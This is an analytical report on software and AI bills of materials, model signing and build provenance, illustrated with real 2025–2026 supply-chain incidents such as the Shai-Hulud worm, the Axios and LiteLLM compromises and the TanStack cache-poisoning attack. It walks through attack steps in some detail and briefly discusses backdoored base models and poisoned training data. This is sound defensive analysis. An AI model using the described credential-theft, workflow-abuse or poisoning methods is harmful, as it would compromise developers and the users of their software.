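The last line may be the most useful in the file for a clinician, and a tool could not have produced it. Declared entries are worth having, but they are weak evidence when someone wants to deceive.

### Three attacks on the list

The company's build pipeline copies `date-reader` into the client package, so the hospital receives both in one archive. An attacker whose code runs inside that build could alter `date-reader` but keep its name and version, add a package of their own, or take over the program that writes the list. What the hospital can see depends on whether that program ran on the source code, during the build, or on the finished package.

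| Attack | List made from source | List made during the build | List made from the finished package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter `date-reader` | Usual name and version, with the clean hash if there is one | Usual name and version; clean or altered hash, depending on when the tool read the file | Usual name and version, with the altered hash |
| Add a package | No entry | An entry, if the package arrived openly and before the tool ran | An entry, if the code is still recognisable as a package |
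| Control the tool | Safe if the tool runs on another machine | Whatever the attacker wants | Safe if the hospital runs the tool, though the attacker can disguise the code |

In the first row, the alteration can't be detected from the list alone; someone has to make a comparison. If the list contains the clean hash, the hospital can compare it with the hash of the `date-reader` copy in its archive and find that they differ. If the tool read the file after the attacker changed it, the list and the archive match, and only a comparison with the original on npm would reveal the change. Neither comparison works if the pipeline merges all its code into one large file, as many JavaScript projects do, because `date-reader` is then no longer a separate file with its own hash.

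An added package is easier to spot, at least when the attacker is careless. A list made from source will not include it, so a scan of the finished software will find a component with no matching entry. Safronov and colleagues describe how such scanners recognise components in compiled programs by leftover package metadata, pieces of text and features of the programming language. An attacker can strip out much of this evidence, or avoid adding a package by pasting a few lines into the company's own code. The SolarWinds intruders added code this way, as did the imaginary test library, so even a complete and accurate list of components would not have shown either change.

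If an attacker controls the tool that generates the bill of materials, where the tool runs matters more than when. A tool inside the compromised build can list the components of a clean build, and the pipeline will sign that list with the company's genuine identity. The fields for the tool's name and version don't help detect this, because the same tool fills them in.

The remedy is for someone else to make a second list from the finished package. CISA suggests using binary analysis in this way to find components that an SBOM omits. However, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same input, because they read package files and resolve dependencies differently. The hospital would have to distinguish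 an attacker's package from these ordinary differences.

Weights raise a simpler version of the same problem. If the attacker replaces them before the tool computes the hash, the AIBOM will contain a correct hash of the replacement weights.

### Signing a model

A hash in an AIBOM protects the weights only if the hospital got the AIBOM from a trustworthy source. Model signing gives the weights their own signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the part of the Linux Foundation that runs SLSA, publishes a format and a tool for signing models.

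A large model usually arrives as a folder, with the weights split over several files and smaller files for settings and for turning text into numbers. The OpenSSF tool computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with either a Sigstore identity or an ordinary key. The hospital runs the tool on its own copy to recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest and check who signed it.

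If everything matches, the files are the ones the company signed. The check protects the hospital from a mirror that serves altered files, a damaged download, or an intruder who can upload to the company's Hugging Face page but cannot sign as the company. It also covers the settings, which people tend to forget and which can change what a model does.

The signature is not evidence of how the model behaves. A model that marks every letter from one postcode as "not urgent" can have a signature as valid as a fair model's. If the base model contained a backdoor, or somebody had poisoned the training letters, the company would sign the resulting weights without knowing. The signature also doesn't cover anything done to the weights before signing, or an adapter that the hospital loads on top of them afterwards. A signed pickle file can still run commands when it loads.

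### Proposals for verifiable AIBOMs

A model signature covers only the finished model. TAIBOM, proposed by Safronov and colleagues, extends signing back through training. The developer signs each dataset, the training code with its SBOM, the settings, the weights and the serving code, and each record refers to the hashes of its inputs. The hospital could follow these links from its running system back to particular datasets. When someone finds a flaw in a training library, the links can also be used to identify the models trained with it, whereas an ordinary SBOM identifies only the library.

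Safronov and colleagues tested the design by comparing it on paper with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four situations: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering, and tracing a vulnerability. They did not attack it. They also say CycloneDX has no explicit model of workflows, which is somewhat unfair because its format has a section for the workflows, tasks and steps that produced a component.

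Safronov and colleagues' claim about poisoned data needs the most care. TAIBOM compares a dataset's hash with the signed one, so it can detect changes made after signing, but data poisoned before signing will pass with a valid signature. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted", in their sense, doesn't have to mean secure, and that it depends on honest dataset providers, honest signing authorities and a secure signing system. They leave for later the question of how to withdraw signatures once a dataset or script turns out to be bad.

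For datasets that run to petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample. But poisoning may need only a few altered records, which the sample can miss. If the sample is a random 1% of the data blocks, each altered block has a 99% chance of being left out, and ten altered blocks have about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of all being left out. An attacker who can find out which blocks are in the sample can avoid detection every time by altering only the others.

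The system that Radanliev and colleagues built measures more and relies less on what people declare. They designed it for trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Their example is a model that predicts cancer risk. Small programs record the analysis before, during and after the run. They list the installed packages, detect libraries loaded during the run, look up known vulnerabilities, and compute hashes of the model, the results and the container (the packaged software environment for the analysis). The system then signs the record, which ties a published table of results to the exact software that produced it. Neither CISA nor the G7 asks for this link. The record still identifies the training data only by a declared dataset name and identification number.

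Radanliev and colleagues tested the system on 17 workflows with 6,520 components, and it found 181 distinct vulnerabilities. In a comparison with two established scanners, 96.2% of its matches were correct, and it caught 91.4% of those it should have found. It missed the others mainly because of undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers. It cut an analyst's checking time from 110 minutes to 41. When the researchers used the records to recreate the software at four sites, the containers were bit-for-bit identical at three.

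The system did well in these tests of record-keeping, though they don't show how it would handle deliberately false information. In one test it caught every fault in 25 AIBOM files, but these were faults such as missing hashes and badly formatted dates. The checking program printed in the paper confirms that each component has a text string for its hash. It doesn't recompute the hash or require a signature, so an invented hash would pass. The recording programs also run in the same container as the analysis, so hostile code there could interfere with them. This is the case in which the attacker controls the tool.

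### Finding exposure after an incident

Advocates of SBOMs mostly claim that the list helps in emergencies like Log4j, which is a more modest claim than that it detects attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on a shared vision of software bill of materials* describes it as a way to find out whether a given component is present, and CISA argues that this makes the response to a new vulnerability significantly faster. Suppliers can then send a second machine-readable document, in a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), to tell customers whether the flaw affects the product, so that they don't rush to fix something harmless.

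This case is persuasive, partly because it requires much less of the list. Suppose someone discovers that version 3.1.0 of `date-reader` was already malicious when its developers published it. The twelve-person company is also a victim and had no reason to hide the component, so its AIBOM lists it correctly and the hospital can find it in minutes. Declared entries can help in the same way. If `open-base-model` turns out to contain a backdoor, the company's typed statement that it fine-tuned that model is enough to warn the hospital, provided the company was honest and knew where its base model came from.

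The list still has to contain the right details. A list made during the build gives the exact version, but one made from source may give only a range, such as `date-reader` 3.0 or later, so the hospital can't tell which version it has. If the malicious package was the test library, a list of what the product needs to run won't help the hospital, because it leaves that library out. The company could trace the affected releases only if it had also recorded its build tools, which CycloneDX allows but CISA's minimum does not require.

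## The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and other attacks with stolen publishing credentials

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish malicious releases from the developers' own accounts. Users could not detect these releases by checking which account had published them, so they had to compare their installed packages with lists of infected versions.

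### The September wave

Two official notices describe how the worm spread: CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* and CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws. Together the notices give these steps:

1. A developer or an automated build installed an infected package, and the package's install script started a malicious program.
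2. The program searched the machine for credentials, including GitHub access tokens, keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and secrets that build services hold for their pipelines. It did this with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding secrets that people have left in files by mistake.
3. It sent the credentials to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository named after the worm.
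4. It logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to other packages and published new versions of them.

Installing one of the new versions could start the cycle again. The worm did not have to exploit a flaw in npm, because it used valid credentials from accounts with the right to publish. CERT/CC names CrowdStrike, the security company that analysed the SolarWinds malware, among the alleged victims.

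CISA told organisations to start by checking their lockfiles, which are kept with a project's source code and record the exact version of every package the install program selected, including dependencies of dependencies. It also told them to search any stored copies of downloaded packages, because an infected copy can remain there after npm deletes the original. It told them to replace all developer credentials immediately and pin their dependencies to known safe releases from before September 16. A release from before that date was not necessarily safe, since the security company Socket had disclosed the attack on September 15.

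CISA's alert does not mention SBOMs. An SBOM with exact versions could have shown whether a finished product, such as the hospital's booking system, contained an infected package. But Shai-Hulud attacked any machine that installed an infected package, even if the package never ended up in a product, so a library that the twelve-person company used only for testing could have exposed the company's tokens. A lockfile normally lists such libraries, while an SBOM may omit them. But a lockfile shows only which versions a project would install, so an investigator still has to find out which machines installed them and when.

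### A workflow flaw at PostHog

The worm returned on November 24, 2025. Datadog Security Labs counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The company estimated that the worm had stolen data from over 500 GitHub users, and called this a lower bound. The new version ran before a package was installed instead of after, so it could act even if the installation failed. Variants were still appearing almost a year later, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

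One of the first victims in November was PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites and apps. ilert's *Posthog*, a summary of PostHog's post-mortem, traces the attack to a GitHub workflow that assigned a reviewer to each pull request, which is how outsiders propose changes to a project. The workflow ran with the repository's privileges, but it also ran a script that the pull request could change.

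On November 18 an attacker opened a pull request with an altered script and quickly closed it, but the script had already run and sent the attacker an access token belonging to one of PostHog's bots. Five days later the attacker used this token to change another workflow so that it revealed all the secrets GitHub held for the project, including the token for publishing on npm. Malicious releases appeared at 04:11 UTC on November 24, and PostHog had removed them by 09:30.

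Makari dates the flaw to September 11 in *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities*, an analysis for the security firm Aikido. GitHub had warned about the flaw, but nobody had acted. Makari says it was open for 74 days before the attacker exploited it, counting to the malicious releases, but PostHog's timeline puts its first use on day 68.

An SBOM or a build attestation would not have revealed this weakness, because the workflow for assigning reviewers did not build anything. The bot's token gave the attacker more than one way to proceed. An attacker who can write to the repositories may be able to add malicious code to the source and let the project's own pipeline build it, in which case the provenance will be accurate. PostHog's attacker instead took the npm token and used it to publish directly.

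Removing the releases from npm did not remove every copy. GitLab's *GMS-2025-800* (2025) records that an automated service had already converted one of them into a Java package and placed it on Maven Central, the main Java registry. The Java package had a different identifier, so a company that searched its SBOMs only for the npm package could have missed it.

### Postman's missing lockfile

Postman makes tools for developers whose programs exchange data over the internet. Its security chief, Chehab, describes the attack in *Root Cause Analysis*. On the afternoon of November 23, Pacific time, the worm infected packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source project that some Postman services depended on. Five hours later, at 9 p.m., an automated build started in a Postman repository without a proper lockfile, and it installed the infected packages.

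The build also had access to an npm token that could publish many of Postman's packages. Seventeen of them lacked a setting that requires a second factor and refuses tokens. Over the next fifteen minutes, the worm published three infected versions of each, 51 in all. Postman's staff noticed the unusual publishing about three hours later and revoked the token within half an hour.

According to Chehab, the infected packages were available for about six hours before the last one was gone, but the report's own timeline shows a longer period. Postman had dealt with 13 packages by about 2 a.m., five hours after the build. It couldn't withdraw the other four under npm's rules because other public packages depended on them, so it marked them as deprecated and asked npm for help. npm removed them just before 8 a.m., almost eleven hours after the build.

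A lockfile could have helped trace this infection and could also have prevented it, because the build would have kept using older AsyncAPI packages until someone updated the file. An SBOM would have been less useful. Even if a tool had recorded the exact infected versions during the build, the worm would probably have finished publishing before anyone read the list.

Postman's timeline also helps establish where the November wave began. Trigger.dev, which makes software for running long background tasks, says it started with PostHog at 04:11 UTC, but Postman's report dates AsyncAPI's infection to about four hours earlier. Makari found that AsyncAPI had a workflow flaw similar to PostHog's.

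### An infected laptop at Trigger.dev

On the evening of November 24, a Germany-based engineer at Trigger.dev tried out a new project and installed its dependencies. The installation finished normally while the malware ran in the background. Two hours later, someone began using the engineer's credentials to copy the company's GitHub repositories. Trigger.dev counted 669 copying operations, including repeat copies of the same repository.

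The intruder had access for 17 hours before doing anything visible. Then, in ten minutes, they overwrote 199 branches of source code and closed 42 pull requests. Employees noticed because the automatic notifications flooded a chat channel, and they cut off the account about four minutes later.

None of Trigger.dev's own packages was infected. The engineer's laptop had no npm publishing token, and the company already required a second factor to publish. This is one of the few victims' reports that show a defence working, though the company might never have written it if the intruder hadn't vandalised the repositories.

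Trigger.dev never found out which package had infected the laptop. The engineer may have deleted the experimental project afterwards, along with any lockfile in it. PostHog's and Postman's infected releases were no longer on npm by the time of the infection, so the malware must have come from another project's package or from a stored copy. SBOMs for Trigger.dev's products would not have helped, since the engineer's experiment was not part of those products.

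The laptop's trash folder also contained a more dangerous credential, a private key for Trigger.dev's GitHub app, which had permission to read and change code in customers' repositories. An attacker with the key and a customer's identification number could have altered that customer's source code before the customer's pipeline built it. Trigger.dev found no sign that anyone had misused the key, but said it could not completely rule this out.

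### Axios and OpenAI's signing workflow

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and that experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how the attacker got in. About two weeks earlier, someone posing as the founder of a real company had invited the maintainer to a chat workspace with the company's branding and what looked like profiles of its staff. In a later video meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer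 and, through it, the npm account.

The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC. Users began reporting it around 01:00, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first release.

The attacker added the dependency `plain-crypto-js` to axios, and the dependency's install script ran the malware. A lockfile would have recorded the new dependency. UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that inspecting the installed package afterwards was less informative, because the malware left a clean description file behind. An SBOM made from the installed files could still have listed `plain-crypto-js`, but an investigator would have had to know that the name itself was a sign of infection.

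One of the machines that ran the malicious version of axios was part of OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the certificate that shows Mac users a program comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave users until May 8 to update their apps. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software.

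OpenAI named two mistakes in the workflow. It referred to one component by a movable label instead of a fixed commit hash, and it had no cooldown, a rule that blocks installation of a new release until it has been public for a set time. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept this version out, because npm removed it within three hours.

If the attacker had stolen the certificate, they could have signed malware as OpenAI. An SBOM for the finished Mac apps might not have listed axios, because it may have been used only in the signing process.

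### LiteLLM's security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single way to call language models from different companies. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. They appear to have bypassed the project's pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the stolen credentials to Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran one that attackers had compromised. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for PyPI and other registries, so the scanner could read credentials it did not need. Attackers also used a token exposed through Trivy against a second Python package, telnyx.

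PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM put the period at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and nobody is known to have spotted the attack within 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says researchers at FutureSearch discovered it after 69 minutes.

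LiteLLM published programs to help users search their automated build logs and find out whether they had installed a bad version. Users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, were safe because LiteLLM had locked the image's dependencies to specific versions. To check whether earlier releases were clean, LiteLLM's staff compared the previous 20 PyPI releases with the source code and found no tampering. Provenance could have identified the commit and workflow behind each release, but someone would still have had to compare the contents.

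### Would anyone have noticed missing provenance?

A stolen npm or PyPI token lets an attacker upload a file, but not obtain a Sigstore certificate for the project's release workflow. A release without provenance should therefore look suspicious if the project's earlier releases normally had it, but this helps only if a person or tool checks.

| Publisher | How it published before the attack | Would missing provenance have looked unusual? |
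|---|---|---|
| PostHog | With a stored npm token | Not established |
| Postman | With a stored npm token | Not established |
| axios | By trusted publishing, at least for version 1.14.0 | Yes, for version 1.14.1 |
| LiteLLM | With a stored PyPI token | Probably not |

PostHog and Postman both adopted trusted publishing after the attacks. Their earlier releases may already have had provenance, because npm also lets a project add it when publishing from its pipeline with a token. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards too, but on PyPI, attestations come with trusted publishing, so LiteLLM's users probably had no earlier attestations to compare with.

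Axios is the clearest case. Datadog Security Labs found that the project had published version 1.14.0 from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, while the attacker uploaded 1.14.1 directly from the stolen account. A reader's comment in *Post Mortem* (Kyro38, 2026), an online discussion of the attack, says that legitimate version 1 releases had provenance and the malicious one did not. The comment alone is weak evidence, but it fits Datadog's account, because a direct upload would not come with provenance from the project's workflow.

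The difference did not stop the installation because npm's install program did not require provenance. OpenAI's signing workflow downloaded and ran version 1.14.1. A tool that refused any release with weaker evidence than the previous one could have rejected the package. PyPI says attestations let users detect an unusual release, but users have to check them, and automated builds install packages without anyone watching.

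Such a rule would also have had limits in some of these cases. Postman's infected build was already running inside GitHub Actions. If that workflow had been allowed to request identity tokens, the malware might have obtained genuine provenance, as attackers did in other cases in 2026.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

These attacks are known because somebody discovered them, often by luck. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. Trigger.dev's intruder went unnoticed for 17 hours, then gave themselves away by vandalising repositories. Shai-Hulud was easy to notice because it published hundreds of packages and posted stolen credentials in public. An attack that altered one little-known package and stole data quietly would be less likely to be reported. The SolarWinds intruders went undiscovered for about eight months after their first infected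 update.

The reports also can't show how often a defence worked. A company whose lockfile kept out the infected AsyncAPI packages had nothing to investigate and no reason to publish anything. The closest thing to a measurement is PyPI's estimate, based on LiteLLM's usual download rate, that 40 to 50% of installations during the attack fetched the latest version automatically. The others presumably stayed on an older version, but the estimate doesn't show whether lockfiles, cooldowns or something else protected them. The number of victims may also be lower than the 119,000 downloads, since one automated build may download the same package many times a day.

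The same problem affects the case for trusted publishing. PostHog, Postman and LiteLLM all used stored tokens when they were attacked, but that would be unsurprising if most publishers did. Estimating how much trusted publishing reduces the risk would require knowing how many similar projects used each method and how often attackers compromised them.

LiteLLM offers a before-and-after comparison, but for only one project. After the March attack it moved to trusted publishing, which was supposed to leave no long-lived PyPI token to steal. In October attackers took over the release pipeline and published another malicious version. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports the company's account that in May it had accidentally published the master key to a system that runs its AI agents. Staff removed the file from the public repository and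 identified the key as one to revoke, but never revoked it.

On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. They used the owner's privileges to steal tokens from two engineers. On October 21 they switched off protections on the source code and changed the release pipeline to fetch its source from a repository with almost the same name, `Berri-AI` instead of `BerriAI`.

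Normally, a LiteLLM release needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. PyPI blocked the malicious version after about an hour and 45 minutes.

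## Attacks of 2026 in which malicious packages carried valid attestations

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. All 84 had valid provenance attestations. TanStack already used trusted publishing, which PostHog, Postman and LiteLLM adopted only after attackers had stolen their tokens. The attacker got TanStack's release pipeline to run code that published the packages with the pipeline's own identity token, so they didn't need an npm token.

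### From a pull request to 84 releases

TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the project published the same day, gives this sequence (all times are UTC):

1. On May 10 the attacker made a fork of TanStack's repository, meaning a copy under their own account, and renamed it so that it would be harder to find.
2. At 10:49 the next morning they opened a pull request from the fork. TanStack's main test workflow waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Another workflow, which measured how a change would affect the size of the libraries, started without approval and ran in the trusted context of TanStack's own repository.
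3. At 11:11 the attacker added malicious code to the pull request, and the size workflow ran it. The code altered a collection of downloaded packages. At 11:29 this collection went into the repository's build cache, under the name that the release pipeline would look for.
4. At 11:31 the attacker replaced the contribution with TanStack's existing code, closed the pull request and deleted the branch. Anyone who looked at the pull request now saw no changes, but the altered files were still in the cache.
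5. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change from somebody else, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them. They took its identity token from the build machine's memory and published the first malicious versions at 19:20:39.
6. Another accepted change had started a second run at 19:16. It loaded the same files, and a second malicious version of each package reached npm at 19:26:14.

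The person who wrote the size workflow had seen part of the danger and put outsiders' code in a separate job with read-only permissions, but those permissions don't control who can write to the cache. GitHub also let workflows of this kind share a cache with the release pipeline. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described such attacks in 2024. The trigger that let the size workflow start without approval was also a well-known hazard, but TanStack had never audited its workflows for it.

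When TanStack published its account, it had not yet confirmed from the logs that the size workflow had used the cache. The workflow probably had, because the cache entry appeared 18 minutes after the malicious code, under exactly the right name.

The number of malicious releases is better established than in most such attacks. TanStack scanned all 295 of its packages and found 42 affected, with two malicious versions each. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), a report for the security company StepSecurity, lists the same number of TanStack packages and versions. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) gives the same totals and the same six-minute window, and adds that the attacker had not modified the release workflow.

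The speed of detection is less clear. According to TanStack's summary, StepSecurity spotted the attack within 20 minutes. In its timeline, a different researcher opened the first public report at about 19:50, roughly 29 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the last. Either way, outsiders found the attack, and TanStack had no alarm on its own releases.

The malicious versions also stayed available after the warning, because the npm rule that had hindered Postman meant TanStack could withdraw almost none of them. TanStack had to mark them as deprecated and wait for npm's staff, which it says added hours of delay.

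### What the attestations contained

Kurmi published the main fields of an attestation from one malicious release. They compare with those of a genuine release as follows:

| Field | Genuine release | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | `TanStack/router` |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | `release.yml` |
| Branch | `main` | `main` |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner | GitHub-hosted runner |
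| Run | Address of a real run | Address of a real run |
| Hash | Matches the package | Matches the package |

The addresses and hashes differ between the two columns, as they do between any two genuine releases. The publishing account was also the same, because the attacker used TanStack's trusted-publishing arrangement. If the hospital had used a TanStack library and checked its provenance, its tool would have accepted the malicious version. SLSA acknowledges that even a strict rule about the expected builder would not have blocked it.

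Other evidence did differ:

- Both release runs ended in failure, because the malicious code broke TanStack's tests.
- The pipeline therefore skipped its own publishing step, but new packages appeared on npm while it was running.
- Each malicious version had a new dependency called `@tanstack/setup`, which does not exist on npm. It pointed to a commit in the attacker's fork. GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original project's address, so the link seemed to lead to TanStack's own repository.
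- Each archive contained a 2.3-megabyte file that wasn't on the package's list of files to publish. Kurmi compared two versions of one package and found that the archive had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes.

The attacker had marked the new dependency as optional and designed it to fail as soon as its script had run. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, npm then silently discarded it, leaving no trace among the installed packages. An SBOM made from the installed software would therefore have omitted the dependency, although a tool that read the package's own list of dependencies could have included it.

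SLSA recommends an alarm for packages that appear during a failed run, but standard tools for checking provenance don't provide one. Such an alarm could have gone off quickly here, because GitHub recorded the first run as failed at 19:20:47, eight seconds after the first malicious releases and more than five minutes before the second batch. But TanStack considers it luck that the malicious code broke the tests. If the tests had kept working, the pipeline would have continued to its normal publishing step, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

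The attestations did help investigators. Each one contained the address of the run that produced the package, so anyone could look up that run and see that its tests had failed and it had skipped the publishing step. An attacker who uploads a package with a stolen npm token leaves no link to a build run.

### Did the attack defeat Build Level 3?

Kurmi described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and others repeated the claim. VentureBeat reported that every malicious version had such an attestation. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* called this a "critical security first" and cited it as proof that attackers can defeat controls on the build process.

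The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but that the build service that produced them had never met Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation. The attack broke all three isolation rules that Level 3 adds. One run planted files in another's cache, the build steps could reach the identity that signs provenance, and code from an earlier run influenced a later one. The project argues that a service that enforced those rules would have prevented the attack.

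SLSA is right about the label, though it has an interest in defending its framework. The attestation that Kurmi printed contains a format version, SLSA provenance version 1, but no level. The level depends on the builder, which here was an ordinary GitHub machine, and GitHub promises only Level 2 for those by default. VentureBeat's wording is also too broad, because its count of malicious versions includes Python packages on PyPI, whose attestations usually don't describe a build.

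SLSA's claim that Level 3 would have prevented the attack needs qualification, though it holds for the route this attacker took. With isolated caches, the files from the pull request would never have reached the release pipeline, and the attack would have ended at 11:29 that morning.

A Level 3 service would still have signed accurate provenance for the altered files if the malicious code had arrived in a dependency that the release pipeline downloaded itself, like the imaginary test library in the hospital's client package. SLSA admits that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, the build-time guarantees "are already behind them", and that no rule about the resulting attestation can repair the damage.

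Level 3 would still have made such an attack harder. Without access to the signing identity, the malicious code would have depended on the pipeline to publish the altered files. TanStack's tests failed and stopped the pipeline, so those files would not have reached users, though a more careful attacker would have avoided breaking the tests.

SLSA's rules protect the identity that signs provenance, but the project and the registry control who may upload a package. On GitHub, a pipeline can use an identity token both to obtain a Sigstore certificate and to log in to npm. If a project put its signing out of an attacker's reach but left its uploading exposed, someone who stole a token could still publish a malicious package, though not with Level 3 provenance. Only users whose tools required Level 3 would be safe, and npm's install program did not require even Level 2.

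SLSA advises projects to choose a build service that isolates caches between builds, but it doesn't name one. GitHub's method for reaching Level 3 is to use the shared workflow. If that workflow loads files from the repository's ordinary cache, altered files can enter the build the same way they entered TanStack's pipeline. A project could therefore follow GitHub's instructions and believe it had reached Level 3 without the isolation that SLSA describes.

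Level 2 still protects users from an impostor who registers a package with a convincing name, because the impostor can't obtain provenance from the genuine project's repository. The TanStack attacker could obtain it because their code was running inside the genuine project's pipeline.

### Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and OpenAI

The malicious TanStack packages contained a worm, which Kurmi calls Mini Shai-Hulud and attributes to a group known as TeamPCP. Like the original Shai-Hulud worm, it spread using stolen credentials, but it could also request its own Sigstore certificates. In a pipeline with permission to request identity tokens, it could publish the victim's packages with genuine provenance, then spread to the next victim in the same way.

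Within 48 hours the worm had spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI, with 403 malicious versions, according to a count by the security company Mend that VentureBeat reported. TanStack's packages accounted for about a fifth of those versions.

Two AI companies were among the victims. Kurmi lists six malicious versions of three npm packages from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and one malicious version of its Python package. Programs use these packages to send requests to Mistral's models, directly or through Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The list also includes one version of Guardrails AI's Python package, which checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Kurmi doesn't show attestations for any of these releases, so it isn't established that they had valid provenance like TanStack's.

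The packages contain ordinary code that runs alongside a model. A customer of either company could have had an AIBOM that listed the correct model and weight hash while the worm copied passwords and cloud keys from the same server.

OpenAI was affected because its employees used TanStack's software. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices, which had not yet received the cooldown setting the company was rolling out after the Axios attack. The intruders then entered a few internal source code repositories that the employees could use and took what OpenAI describes as limited credential material.

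Those repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Macs, iPhones and Windows and, according to its customer Q&A, Android. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced them all. Mac users had until June 12 to update their apps, only five weeks after the deadline OpenAI had set because of the Axios attack.

OpenAI hired outside investigators and reported no misuse of the stolen credentials, no access to customers' data and no changes to its published software. The statement came two days after the attack, so it could cover only early misuse. The evidence against misuse is fairly strong for Mac apps, which developers submit to Apple for a security check called notarisation. OpenAI reviewed every submission made with the old certificates and arranged for Apple's system to refuse any more made with them. Windows programs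 don't require an equivalent check, so the finding depends more on nobody having come across a fake.

The TanStack attack on May 11 also hit Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. The security firm Mandiant began its own investigation on June 1, with access to the company's logs, and similarly found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

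### Malicious commits at Red Hat and keyv

TanStack cleared its caches and fixed the size workflow on the evening of the attack. Within a month, attackers obtained valid provenance for malicious packages more simply, by putting the malicious code in the source.

On June 1 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits to several of the company's repositories. The commits belonged to no branch, so they bypassed code review. The attacker then started the projects' own workflows, which published at least 32 infected packages. Together the malicious versions averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attestations were accurate, because the projects' own pipelines had built the packages.

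A much larger wave began on August 4 with keyv, a small JavaScript library for storing data. An attacker took over the GitHub account of its maintainer, who also runs several related packages. The security company Cycode dates the first malicious commit to 09:02 UTC and the first infected release of keyv to 09:35. Infected releases of related packages followed over the next hour. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

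The attacker pushed the commit directly to the main branch and let the project's workflow publish it. VentureBeat's *The Shai-Hulud npm worm didn't fake its security check* reports that the malicious releases had valid provenance signatures. The hospital could have traced the attestation for keyv to the exact commit, but it would have had to read the code there to find the malware.

Counts of the August wave vary widely, partly because people counted different things:

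| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aikido | 9 packages | keyv and eight related packages |
| Chainguard | 10 packages | The core packages |
| Elastic Security Labs | More than 400 packages | The whole wave |
| CSA Singapore | More than 1,300 releases | The whole wave, as of August 6 |
| StepSecurity | 444 packages, 2,212 releases | The whole wave |

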